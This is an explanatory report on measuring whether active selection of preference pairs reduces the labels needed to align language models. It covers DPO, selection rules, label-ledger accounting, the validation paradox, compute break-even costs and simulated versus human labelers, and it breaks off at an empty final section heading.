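# Measuring whether a preference-based alignment method needs fewer labels

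## What it means to align a model with fewer labels

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. It needs further training to become an assistant that answers questions helpfully, and much of that training uses preference labels. Each label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Aligning a model, in the narrow sense used in this literature, means shifting its responses toward the ones that labelers prefer.

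Labels cost money. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used comparison data covering 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In a field like medicine, each label may need an expert's knowledge and careful thought, as Zhao and Jun note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). Researchers have therefore turned to active learning, in which they try to find the pairs of responses whose labels will help training most, rather than labeling whatever pairs turn up.

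### One label, and the model of how it arises

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which the prompt asks a language model to classify the sentiment of a remark as negative or positive, without giving reasons. The remark is that about 20% of the water we take in comes from foods like lettuce and cucumbers. The model produces two responses, "positive" and "Neutral." A labeler who reads the remark as cheerful health advice picks "positive". Another might read it as a flat statement of fact and pick "Neutral.", even though the prompt didn't offer that option. The label records only the pick, so two labelers who pick the same response produce identical data, even if one found the choice obvious and the other was nearly undecided.

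To learn from such data, a training method needs some account of how scores lead to choices. Most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, and that the probability of a choice depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

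Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

If "positive" has a score of 2 and "Neutral." has a score of 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$. Labelers should then pick "positive" about 73 times in 100, and the other 27 labels will favor the lower-scoring response even if no labeler makes a mistake. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

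### Training on the labels

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for producing responses) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. The second stage needs no new labels (Ouyang and colleagues ran theirs on 31,000 unlabeled prompts), so all the human judgment reaches the policy through the reward model.

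Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. For any reward function, mathematics gives the policy that best trades high reward against drift from the starting model: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Run that equation backwards and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the labels:

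$$\text{DPO loss for one pair} = -\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The policy's implicit score for a response, $s(y)$, measures how much likelier the response has become since training started. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all labeled pairs. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen even while both become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one,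 the difference between the two scores is $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, and the loss for this pair is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how wrongly the policy's implicit scores order its two responses. The weight is 0.5 when the responses score equally, near 1 when the rejected response scores much higher, and near 0 when the preferred response scores much higher.

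### Where the pairs come from

In offline collection, the pairs exist before training begins. A fixed model generates the responses, or the developers download a public dataset. The original form of DPO works this way. In online collection, the policy generates its own pairs as it trains. Labelers judge a batch, the developers update the policy, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Some methods fall between the two. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating collection with the current best policy, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

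The case for online collection is that labels on a policy's old responses become less useful as the policy improves. Labels on two clumsy answers from last week's model are of limited help in choosing between the two decent ones it writes now. But online collection can't rely on a stored set of labels, because the responses don't exist until the policy writes them. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) therefore needed fresh labels for many combinations of dataset, selection rule and seed. They judged human labeling impractical at that scale and used GPT-4 as the labeler.

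Online collection and active selection are separate choices. A team can collect labels online but choose the pairs at random, or actively select pairs from a fixed pool. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) presents both an online and an offline version of its selection method. Comparing an online method that uses active selection with an offline method that selects at random changes both choices at once.

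### Deciding which pairs to label

The loop in Muldrew and colleagues' paper is typical. It draws a large batch of prompts, has the current policy write two responses to each, scores every pair by some rule, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeler. It then retrains the policy and repeats until the label budget runs out. The scoring rule is the selection strategy, and it differs between methods.

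Random selection chooses examples to label without scoring them. It takes almost no computation and gives a fair sample of the prompts, so it is both the natural baseline and a better strategy than it sounds.

Uncertainty rules favor cases where the model's predictions are least decided, but "uncertain" has two meanings in this work. Muldrew and colleagues measure the entropy of the policy's responses, which is high for prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. Other rules use the entropy of the predicted label, which peaks when the predicted preference is 0.5, so they select near-ties. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives a chess analogy in which a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either. Zhao and Jun also favor near-ties, but they label pairs whose estimated score difference still has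 a confidence interval that includes zero. If the whole interval lies above zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval is.

A third family does nearly the reverse and picks pairs with a large predicted quality gap. Muldrew and colleagues base their argument for this on the DPO gradient. If the policy's implicit scores strongly favor one response and the labeler picks the other, that pair gets close to the maximum weight and produces a large correction. But if the labeler agrees with the scores, the label barely changes the parameters. Muldrew and colleagues tie the argument to early fine-tuning, when confident mistakes should be common. The method can't rank pairs before the first update, because the policy still equals its starting model and every implicit score is zero.

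Information-gain rules estimate how much a label would change the fitted reward function. This differs from uncertainty about the label, as a second pair from Asghari and colleagues shows. For the same prompt about water, the model also produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Any sensible reward model should score these about equally, so the predicted preference is near 0.5 and a rule based on label entropy would rank the pair near the top. But the labeler would be choosing at random between two wordings. Zhao and Jun's theory avoids this problem by assuming that every pair has some true difference in score.

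The usual remedy is an ensemble, meaning several reward models fitted to the same labels from different random starts. Suppose three of them all predict 0.5 for one pair, and predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for another. The average is 0.5 in both cases. For the first pair, the models agree, so the expected information gain is zero. For the second, a label would favor some models over others, and the expected gain is about 0.19 bits. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* measures this disagreement by the variance of the predictions. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) treats disagreement and expected information gain as two separate rules, though in practice both rank pairs by how much the ensemble's predictions differ.

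Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using classical statistics. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, chooses the batch of pairs that should give the most precise estimate of the reward model's final layer. Each pair's contribution is the distance between the two responses in the model's internal features multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a predicted tie and under 0.05 for a score difference of 3. A pair therefore contributes little if the responses are two phrasings of the same answer, because their features are close, or if the model strongly favors one response, because $p(1-p)$ is small. In a benchmark of eight rules on two datasets and three language models, D-optimal design and a variant of it performed best. However, the benchmark measured only how well the reward model ranked and picked responses, using another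 reward model as the ground truth. It did not include training a policy on the result.

Older experiments give reason to expect less from any one family of selection rules. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short clips of behavior in simulated control tasks and Atari games. It selected clips by ensemble variance and reported that this made performance worse in some tasks. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the same kind of learning, found that uncertainty rules did better than the alternatives, while rules designed to spread queries widely did no better than uniform sampling. Clips of behavior are very different from paragraphs of text, so neither result is strong evidence about language models.

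### Two claims under one name

Papers call methods like these "sample-efficient", which can mean two things. One is higher quality at the same label budget. Mehta and colleagues report performance more than 13% above baseline methods under a restricted budget, and Muldrew and colleagues report an average improvement of 1–6% in win rate, which is roughly how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses to those of a fixed reference model. The other is the same quality at a smaller budget. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for building preference datasets, claims to match or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. Shen and colleagues count either result as a success.

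To calculate either number from the other, you need to know how quickly the baseline improves as labels are added. The figures below are invented win rates for one selection method and for random selection on two tasks.

| Preference labels | Task A, random | Task A, selected | Task B, random | Task B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 60% | 70% |
| 20,000 | 60.7% | 62.6% | 70% | 77% |
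| 40,000 | 61.4% | 63.1% | 77% | 82% |
| 80,000 | 62.0% | 63.5% | 82% | 85% |

On Task A, the selection method adds two points at 10,000 labels, which few users would notice. Random selection needs 80,000 labels to reach the same 62%, so the eightfold saving is real, but it arises mostly because random selection has nearly stopped improving. On Task B, the method adds ten points at 10,000 labels, a large improvement, but random selection catches up with only twice the labels. Readers need both the gain at a fixed number of labels and the label saving at a fixed score to see how the tasks differ.

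The disagreement in the recent literature involves both kinds of claim. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their online method, using simulated human choices, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. In April 2026, Oh, Lee and colleagues found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection in online DPO improved win rates negligibly over picking pairs at random.

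## Fixing the budget and counting every label

The headline result from Asghari and colleagues compares fewer than 20,000 labels with 200,000. Both figures include only the choices used for training. The experiment also needed simulated choices to pick checkpoints, tune settings and measure win rates. Whether a method saves labels depends partly on which of these choices are counted. A team should decide that before the first run, when nobody yet knows which arm the decision will favor.

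A label ledger is a table that lists every use the experiment will make of preference judgments, how many judgments each use is allowed, and whether they count toward the label budget. Both arms of the comparison then get the same total budget.

### What goes in the ledger

| Entry | What the judgments do | On the horizontal axis? |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Enter the loss of the policy or the reward model | Yes |
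| Starting labels | Train the model before selection begins | Yes |
| Tuning and checkpoint selection | Decide the settings, or which saved model to keep | Yes, if every new task needs them again |
| Labels behind a pretrained reward model | Help the method score or choose pairs | No, but state them next to the curve |
| Evaluation judgments | Measure the finished model | No |

The horizontal axis of a budget curve should count every judgment someone would have to buy to get the same model on a new task. A useful test is whether reversing a judgment could have changed the final model. By this test, the axis includes training labels and comparisons used to choose between checkpoints. It excludes comparisons that only measure the finished model's win rate, although these also cost money.

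Starting labels are easy to miss because they are often called something else. Before online training, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses from 10,000 preference pairs, and identifying each chosen response takes a preference label. The online phase then ran for 625 steps of 64 pairs, with each pair used for four updates, so it needed another 10,000 labels (own arithmetic, 625 × 64 ÷ 4). Both arms began from the same fine-tuned model, so the comparison between them is fair, but counting the shared labels reduces the ratio between their totals. If random selection needed 20,000 further labels and active selection needed 10,000, the saving would look twofold. Adding the 10,000 starting labels to each side makes it 30,000 against 20,000, or 1.5-fold.

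How to count tuning labels depends on whether the method must be retuned for each task. If a team finds good settings once, on old data, and never changes them, later users need no tuning labels, and the team's labels should be counted as part of development. If the method needs fresh tuning on each task, users need new tuning labels every time.

Pretrained reward models are the hardest item to account for in the label count. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the active rules score candidate responses with a small ensemble built on top of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a public reward model. The random rule chooses pairs without a reward model. Counting all of the public model's preference data against the active rules would be harsh. But the researchers were motivated by the high cost of labels in expert and low-resource domains, where a public reward model may predict people's preferences much less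 accurately. A team working in such a domain should repeat the test with a backbone that was not trained on preference data, to measure how much of the saving depends on the public model's preference training.

The simulator in the Google DeepMind study is also a reward model, trained on an unstated amount of real human feedback, but it stands in for the people who would give the labels. Neither arm's label count should therefore include the feedback used to train it.

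### Two ledgers worked through

Muldrew and colleagues collected labels from GPT-4 in rounds of 128, ending at 768 labels per run for movie reviews and 512 for summaries of Reddit posts. They measured the win rate four times per run. Each measurement took 1,024 GPT-4 judgments, one for each test prompt, which is more than the number of labels used for training in the longest run.

| Entry | One run on movie reviews | All runs |
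|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 768 | 46,080 |
| Evaluation judgments | 4,096 | 294,912 |
| Choosing GPT-4 as the labeler | none | at least 200 |
| Choosing the number of training epochs | none | no figure given |

The last column multiplies by four selection rules, nine seeds and two datasets (my arithmetic). Evaluation took more than six times as many judgments as training. Because GPT-4's judgments were expensive, the team ran few labeling rounds and spent the money on more seeds.

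None of those 294,912 judgments should be counted on the horizontal axis. The last row of the table, the number of epochs, is a harder case. Muldrew and colleagues chose 50 epochs for the movie reviews and 70 for the summaries after looking at loss curves and win-rate curves on held-out data, for several sizes of training set. A win-rate curve with ten points and 100 judgments per point would take 1,000 judgments, more than the whole training budget. All four selection rules used the same number of epochs, so this doesn't obviously favor any of them. But someone who applies the method to a new task with a budget of 768 labels will have to guess the number of epochs or collect more labels to find it.

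In the Google DeepMind study, selecting a checkpoint for the offline baseline used comparisons that the label count leaves out. Training on all 200,000 prompts in batches of 64 takes about 3,125 parameter updates. The offline arm saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. That makes about 20 checkpoints and 20,000 simulator comparisons, as many as the 20,000 training labels in the headline result (own arithmetic). With human labelers, the number of comparisons might be even higher. The simulator returns a probability for each pair, while a person gives only a pick, so people would have to judge more pairs for an equally precise win rate.

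Adding these comparisons raises the offline arm's total from 200,000 labels to 220,000 and the headline ratio from 10 to 11. Leaving them out therefore makes the online method look slightly worse, provided it needed no checkpoint selection of its own. Asghari and colleagues say that adding a small constant to each training signal stops the online policy from collapsing late in training, which removes the main reason for going back to an earlier checkpoint.

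Tuning could matter far more. The team developed all four of its algorithms by "trial and error" with different designs and settings. A trial of the offline method can reuse the stored labels, but each trial of the online method needs new ones. Ten trial runs at 20,000 labels each would use 200,000 labels, the entire budget of the offline baseline, before the run that appears in the plot. A simulator can generate these labels using only computing time, but human labelers would have to be paid for all of them. A user gets the full tenfold saving only if the published settings work on the user's task without further trials.

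A team can limit this use of labels in advance. With a budget of 10,000 labels, it might set aside 1,000 to choose among five checkpoints, using 200 prompts for each, and train on the other 9,000. Or it can commit to using the last checkpoint and train on all 10,000. Either plan is fine if both arms follow it.

### Prompts, responses and comparisons

In both of those studies, each training prompt produced one pair and one label, so it made no difference whether anyone counted prompts or labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* it makes a large difference. The judge there, a large language model, never compares two responses directly. It scores each response alone, from 1 to 5, on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The researchers list how many responses each rule needs scored per prompt:

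| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses scored per prompt | Responses scored for 60,000 prompts | Fewest direct comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and all the active rules | 2 | 120,000 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 240,000 | 3 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 1,800,000 | 43 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The UltraFeedback rule scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin scores all 30 candidates and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better.

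The last two columns are this report's own calculations. The final column is based on the assumption that people compare responses two at a time and never contradict themselves. To find the best and worst of 30 responses, they could first compare 15 pairs, then find the best of the 15 winners in 14 comparisons and the worst of the 15 losers in another 14.

All of these rules reach 60,000 at the same point on a plot with prompts on the x-axis. But MaxMin's dataset requires 15 times as many scored responses as the random one, or 43 times as many labels if they are counted as direct comparisons.

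The claim to match earlier methods with one-sixth of the data changes in the same way. If an active rule needs 10,000 prompts where the others need 60,000, it needs one-sixth as many prompts and scored responses as random selection, because both rules score two responses per prompt. Compared with the UltraFeedback rule, it needs 20,000 scored responses instead of 240,000, a twelvefold saving. It saves no annotation compared with DeltaQwen, which uses none, and DeltaQwen did slightly better than the active rules on the paper's main DPO benchmarks.

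The active rules can require more generated responses than random selection, even when they use fewer prompts. They choose from 30 candidates per prompt, so 10,000 prompts need 300,000 responses. Random selection could pick its two models first and generate only two responses per prompt, or 120,000 for 60,000 prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their active rules reduce annotation but require more generation.

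They also scored all 30 candidates for every prompt in advance, so that they could try many rules on the same scores. This was sensible for research, but it hides how many labels tuning would normally need. The best settings differed between active rules, and also between DPO and reward modeling. They could try each setting without new annotation, but a team without these scores would have to label a partly new set of pairs every time.

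The best unit for the axis is a single judgment by the labeler. If people compare pairs, each comparison counts as one label, so three people judging the same pair produce three labels. If a model scores responses one by one, each scored response counts as one label. Reporting the number of prompts as well lets readers convert between comparisons and scored responses.

### The validation paradox

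To find out whether a selection strategy will save labels on its own task, a team has to label the examples that each strategy under comparison would choose, which uses up the labels the strategy was meant to save. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark study of image classification, calls this problem the validation paradox.

If random selection needs 10,000 labels to reach the target quality and the new active learning strategy needs 5,000, running both takes 15,000. That is 5,000 more than random selection alone, although the team wanted to buy fewer. Testing two more strategies at 5,000 labels each brings the total to 25,000. The extra labels aren't wasted, because the team can train its final model on all the labels it collects.

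With a fixed pool of pairs, the strategies will sometimes choose the same pair, and several arms then share one label. This hardly ever happens in online collection.

The paradox is worst for a team with a single task. A team with a series of similar tasks can make up for the labels used in the first comparison. In the example, the comparison uses 5,000 extra labels and each later task saves 5,000, so one more task is enough if the saving carries over. Lüth and colleagues make a similar argument for their field as a whole, where thorough testing takes more resources once but saves labels each time someone applies the method. They recommend tuning a method on development datasets, then testing it unchanged on datasets not used for tuning.

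Tuning raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Lüth and colleagues tuned their classifiers on a validation set five times the size of the starting training set, which they concede may be impractically large. With this tuning, their model reached about 44% accuracy from 200 training labels, while an earlier study needed 1,000 labels to reach the same accuracy. This result seems to come from their smallest setting for data with ten classes, where the starting set has 50 labels and the validation set has 250. If so, the model used 450 labels in total, and its advantage over the earlier study falls from fivefold to a little over twofold, assuming the earlier study used no validation labels (own arithmetic).

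Evaluation labels are harder to reuse for language models than for image classifiers. The label on an image is the same for every classifier, so 250 labeled images can test a hundred different settings. A win rate compares newly generated responses, and each new checkpoint generates different ones, so testing a hundred settings on 250 prompts takes 25,000 new comparisons. A team can save labels by holding back a fixed set of labeled pairs and checking how often each model's scores agree with them. The same pairs can test any number of settings, but they measure how well a model ranks existing responses, and that can improve without the model's own responses getting better.

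### When the computing costs more than the labels

Selection also takes computing time, which a label count leaves out. Oh and colleagues measured 180.93 seconds per "query-update cycle" for active selection and 8.95 seconds for random selection, both on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor. Active selection took 20.2 times as long because it generates a pool of candidates and scores them. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra time would be hard to justify even if active selection brought small gains, but whether that is right depends on the price of a label.

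Let $c$ be the price of one label, $b$ the computing cost per label under random selection, and $e$ the extra computing cost per label under active selection. Let $\rho$ be the label-saving ratio, the labels that random selection needs divided by the labels that active selection needs. For every label that the active method buys, the random method buys $\rho$. Active selection is cheaper when

$$c + b + e < \rho\,(c + b), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > \frac{e}{\rho - 1} - b$$

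If the processor rents for $3 an hour, the extra 171.98 seconds per cycle cost about 14.3 cents, and a random cycle costs about 0.75 cents in total. The results scale almost exactly in proportion to the assumed rental price.

How many labels a cycle produces is unclear. Oh and colleagues give the times in "s/query", which could mean seconds per label. But they define a cycle as one round of acquiring data plus the updates on the "newly queried batch", and their batch size is 64. The two readings give very different break-even prices (own arithmetic):

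| Label-saving ratio | Break-even price, 64 labels per cycle | Break-even price, 1 label per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 cents | $1.43 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 cents | 57 cents |
| 2 | 0.2 cents | 14 cents |
| 10 | 0.013 cents | 0.8 cents |

The reading of 64 labels per cycle is much more plausible. At one label per cycle, an active run with 10,000 labels would take three weeks on one processor, and the study repeated such runs for many combinations of model, judge and seed. At 64 labels per cycle, the same run takes just under eight hours.

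On that reading, the 20-fold overhead matters little when people supply the labels. Someone who earns $15 an hour and spends two minutes on each comparison costs 50 cents per label, far above every price in the middle column. Even a 10% saving in labels would pay for the computing many times over. If the labeler is a small reward model that costs a hundredth of a cent per comparison, selection doesn't pay for itself even at a tenfold saving. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5 models as labelers, so the cost of computing mattered a lot in their setting. The more serious problem for active selection is that it hardly improved win rates over random selection in their results. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the break-even price grows without limit, and at 1 or below selection can't pay for itself at any label price.

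The factor of 20.2 is also specific to one implementation. In the Google DeepMind study, the online arm without active selection already sampled 16 responses per prompt and sent two, chosen at random, to the simulator. The active arm also sampled 16 and added an ensemble that increased the parameter count by well under 5%. Choosing the pair actively should therefore add little time per label in that study, though Asghari and colleagues give no timings.

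Lüth and colleagues point out that smaller batches let a method choose with more up-to-date information but require more rounds of training, so the right batch size depends on what labels and computing cost. Muldrew and colleagues reset the model after every round and retrained it on all the labels so far. Over six rounds of 128 labels, the model processes a total of 2,688 pairs for each epoch per round, compared with 768 if it trained once at the end. Halving the batch to 64 with the same 768 labels would raise the total to 4,992 (own arithmetic).

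Engineering time can outweigh all of this. Lüth and colleagues include it among the costs that label savings must cover. If building and checking a selection pipeline takes $10,000 of staff time and the pipeline saves 5,000 labels, the staff time adds $2 to the break-even price per label. At a label-saving ratio of 2, that $2 is nearly a thousand times what the extra computing adds.

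## Choosing who supplies the labels

A team testing a selection strategy can pay people to judge new pairs, reuse human judgments from an existing dataset, or simulate the labeler with a reward model or a prompted language model. Reuse and simulation are far cheaper, but each leaves out something a real labeling project would face.

### Why most studies simulate

Different strategies select different pairs to label. In online collection, two seeds of the same strategy also produce different pairs, because the policy writes different responses in each run. Labels bought for one run are therefore of little use in the next. Muldrew and colleagues needed 46,080 training labels for their 72 runs. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison for *AlpacaFarm*. At that price, the training labels for those 72 runs would have cost about $13,800, and the evaluation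 judgments another $88,500 (own arithmetic).

Human labelers are also slow. The online method of Asghari and colleagues updates the policy after every 64 choices, so a run with 20,000 labels has to wait for about 312 batches. If a crowd returned each batch in an hour, the run would take 13 days of round-the-clock labeling, and so would the run for every other arm and seed.

Even teams with stored human labels simulate labels for pairs they collect online. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) used the current policy to generate three new responses to each of 1,000 prompts in every round, then selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labeling. They had human preference datasets for both tasks, but they labeled the new pairs with public reward models trained on human feedback.

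### What replaying a stored dataset leaves out

In a replay, the team hides the labels of an existing dataset and reveals each one when the strategy selects that comparison. The labels come from real people, and the team can run as many strategies and seeds as it likes without buying more. Zhao and Jun tested their rules on existing preference datasets as well as on synthetic data.

The responses in a replay stay the same as the policy improves. A replay therefore can't test whether a strategy picks useful pairs from what the policy currently writes, or whether labeling those pairs leads to better responses in the next round.

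Replaying a stored dataset also narrows the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. If the dataset has only one labeled pair per prompt, a replay can test how a strategy chooses prompts but not how it chooses which responses to compare. Nor can it provide a second label for a pair, because the dataset holds only one.

Replaying stored labels works best for offline methods with a pool much larger than the budget. With 10,000 stored pairs and a budget of 8,000, any two selection strategies share at least 6,000 labels, so their results will be similar however good the selection is.

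### How a simulated labeler chooses

The Google DeepMind study uses a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as its simulator. The model scores the two responses in each pair separately, as $R_1$ and $R_2$, and converts the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, $P = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$. It then randomly picks the first response with probability $P$ and the second otherwise. The training method receives only the pick.

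If the scores are 1.2 and 1.0, for example, $P$ is 0.55. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the first response if the number is below 0.55, and the second otherwise. It therefore selects the lower-scored response in about 45 of 100 draws.

A simpler simulator would always pick the higher-scored response. The table shows how often the random draw would disagree with that choice. For comparison, the third column gives the error rate of a labeler that mistakenly picks the lower-scored response 10% of the time. *B-Pref* includes a simulated teacher of this kind. The last column gives roughly how many random draws are needed for the majority to favor the higher-scored response 95% of the time (own arithmetic).

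| Score gap | Random draw picks the lower score | Labeler with 10% mistakes picks the lower score | Draws needed for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 10% | 270 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 10% | 1 |

Label noise depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and cuts the disagreement from 27% to 12%. Asghari and colleagues don't report how large the gaps were in their experiment, so readers can't tell how noisy the 20,000 labels were.

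They argue that results should be more likely to carry over to people because the Gemini model is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policies and makes more complex choices. That is a reasonable defense of the scores, but the noise may be easier to learn from than human noise because it follows the same Bradley-Terry formula that the method's reward model assumes. Real labelers also misread prompts, get tired and disagree about what makes a good answer.

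### Why noise matters most for close pairs

A strategy that looks for near-ties will use a large share of its labels on pairs like those in the first row of the table. If the simulator always picks the response with the higher score, one label is enough to identify the better response, even when the gap is tiny. With random draws, the same label is right only slightly more than half the time. A simulator without noise can therefore make near-tie strategies look better than they would with human labels, because it labels reliably the pairs that people would find hardest.

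Labels on close pairs are bad only for finding out which response wins. They are still useful for estimating the size of the gap, because under the Bradley-Terry model the win probability changes fastest near a tie. D-optimal design gives such pairs extra weight for this reason. Also, a pair that the model predicts to be a tie may actually have a large gap, especially early in training when the predictions are poor.

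*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) asked four people to judge 50 grammar-correction pairs on which three language-model votes were unanimous and 50 on which they split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it for 77.4% of the unanimous pairs but only 57.9% of the split ones. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. A strategy that seeks disagreement would select more of the split pairs.

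Labeling errors that are equally likely on every pair do more harm to strategies that seek pairs with large predicted gaps. Suppose the policy's implicit scores correctly favor one response by 3. In DPO, a correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.95. If the labeler errs 10% of the time, wrong labels account for 69% of the total weight on such pairs (own arithmetic). *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found DPO to be the most sensitive to label noise of the training methods it tried.

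*B-Pref* tested two learning algorithms on simulated control tasks, both using disagreement-based selection. They did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly when the teacher could be wrong. On one of the harder tasks, they learned more from a teacher that could call a tie than from one that always named the better clip. A simulated teacher should therefore be able to call ties if the human labelers will have that option.

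### AlpacaFarm and the early checks

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in 2023 so that researchers could develop methods on simulated feedback before paying for human feedback. Their labels came from 13 simulated annotators that differed in language model, prompt format, examples and batch size. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random.

Before the flips, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, but its labels were much too consistent. The team measured consistency by how often a new label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people, 26% for the pool, 43% for the pool with flips and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

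The consistency of a single GPT-4 labeler changed which method appeared best. With its labels, generating 1,024 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward looked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning had the higher win rate, 55% against 51%. Over-optimization appeared with the human labels and the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 labeler.

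To check their simulator, Dubois and colleagues trained methods on simulated labels, retrained some on 10,000 pairs labeled by people, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 excluding existing models that they evaluated but did not train. The sizes of the effects matched less well. Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses barely changed the win rate in simulation (36.7% before, 36.6% after), but with people it fell from 44.3% to 37.9%. The study compared training algorithms, not selection strategies. It therefore gives some reason to trust a simulator's ranking of methods, but much less reason to trust a label-saving ratio measured in simulation.

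Muldrew and colleagues chose their labeler with a smaller check, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each labeled 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times on more than 90% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 on about 60%. Coin flips would match on 50%. With 50 pairs, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 72% (own arithmetic), so GPT-3.5 may have been hardly better than chance.

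A labeler can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always chose the longer response would score 100% for consistency. For evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people, Muldrew and colleagues relied on Rafailov and colleagues' earlier finding that it agreed with people on summaries about as often as people agreed with each other. Muldrew and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.05, which makes its answers nearly deterministic. Their best strategy looks for the policy's confident mistakes, so it could benefit from a labeler that rarely makes random mistakes.

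### How simulated and human preferences differ now

More recent studies still find that models agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and language models did so on more than 90%. Agreement between people and models ranged from about 80% to 90%. So replacing one language model with another may change the labels less than replacing one person with another.

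Noise is only part of the difference between human and model evaluators. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted a preference function to each type of evaluator, then measured the error the function couldn't explain and the squared distance between the models' functions and the human one.

| Evaluator | Unexplained error | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.97 |
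| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.14 | 5.16 |
| People | 1.25 | – |

Llama was almost as inconsistent as the people, but its preferences were much further from theirs than GPT-4o's were. Part of the human error comes from different people wanting different things, whereas a simulator's labels all come from a single model. Randomly flipping some of those labels can match the amount of human disagreement without reproducing what people disagree about.

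Human labels also vary with how they are collected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared new human labels with the original human labels for the same pairs. The two sets agreed on 81% of pairs with fairly objective answers and 76% of subjective pairs. When people guided language models and used similar examples retrieved for each case, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. The labeler in a real project may therefore be a person working with a model, in which case a simulator based on unaided crowdworkers would be too noisy.

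### A selection test with human labels

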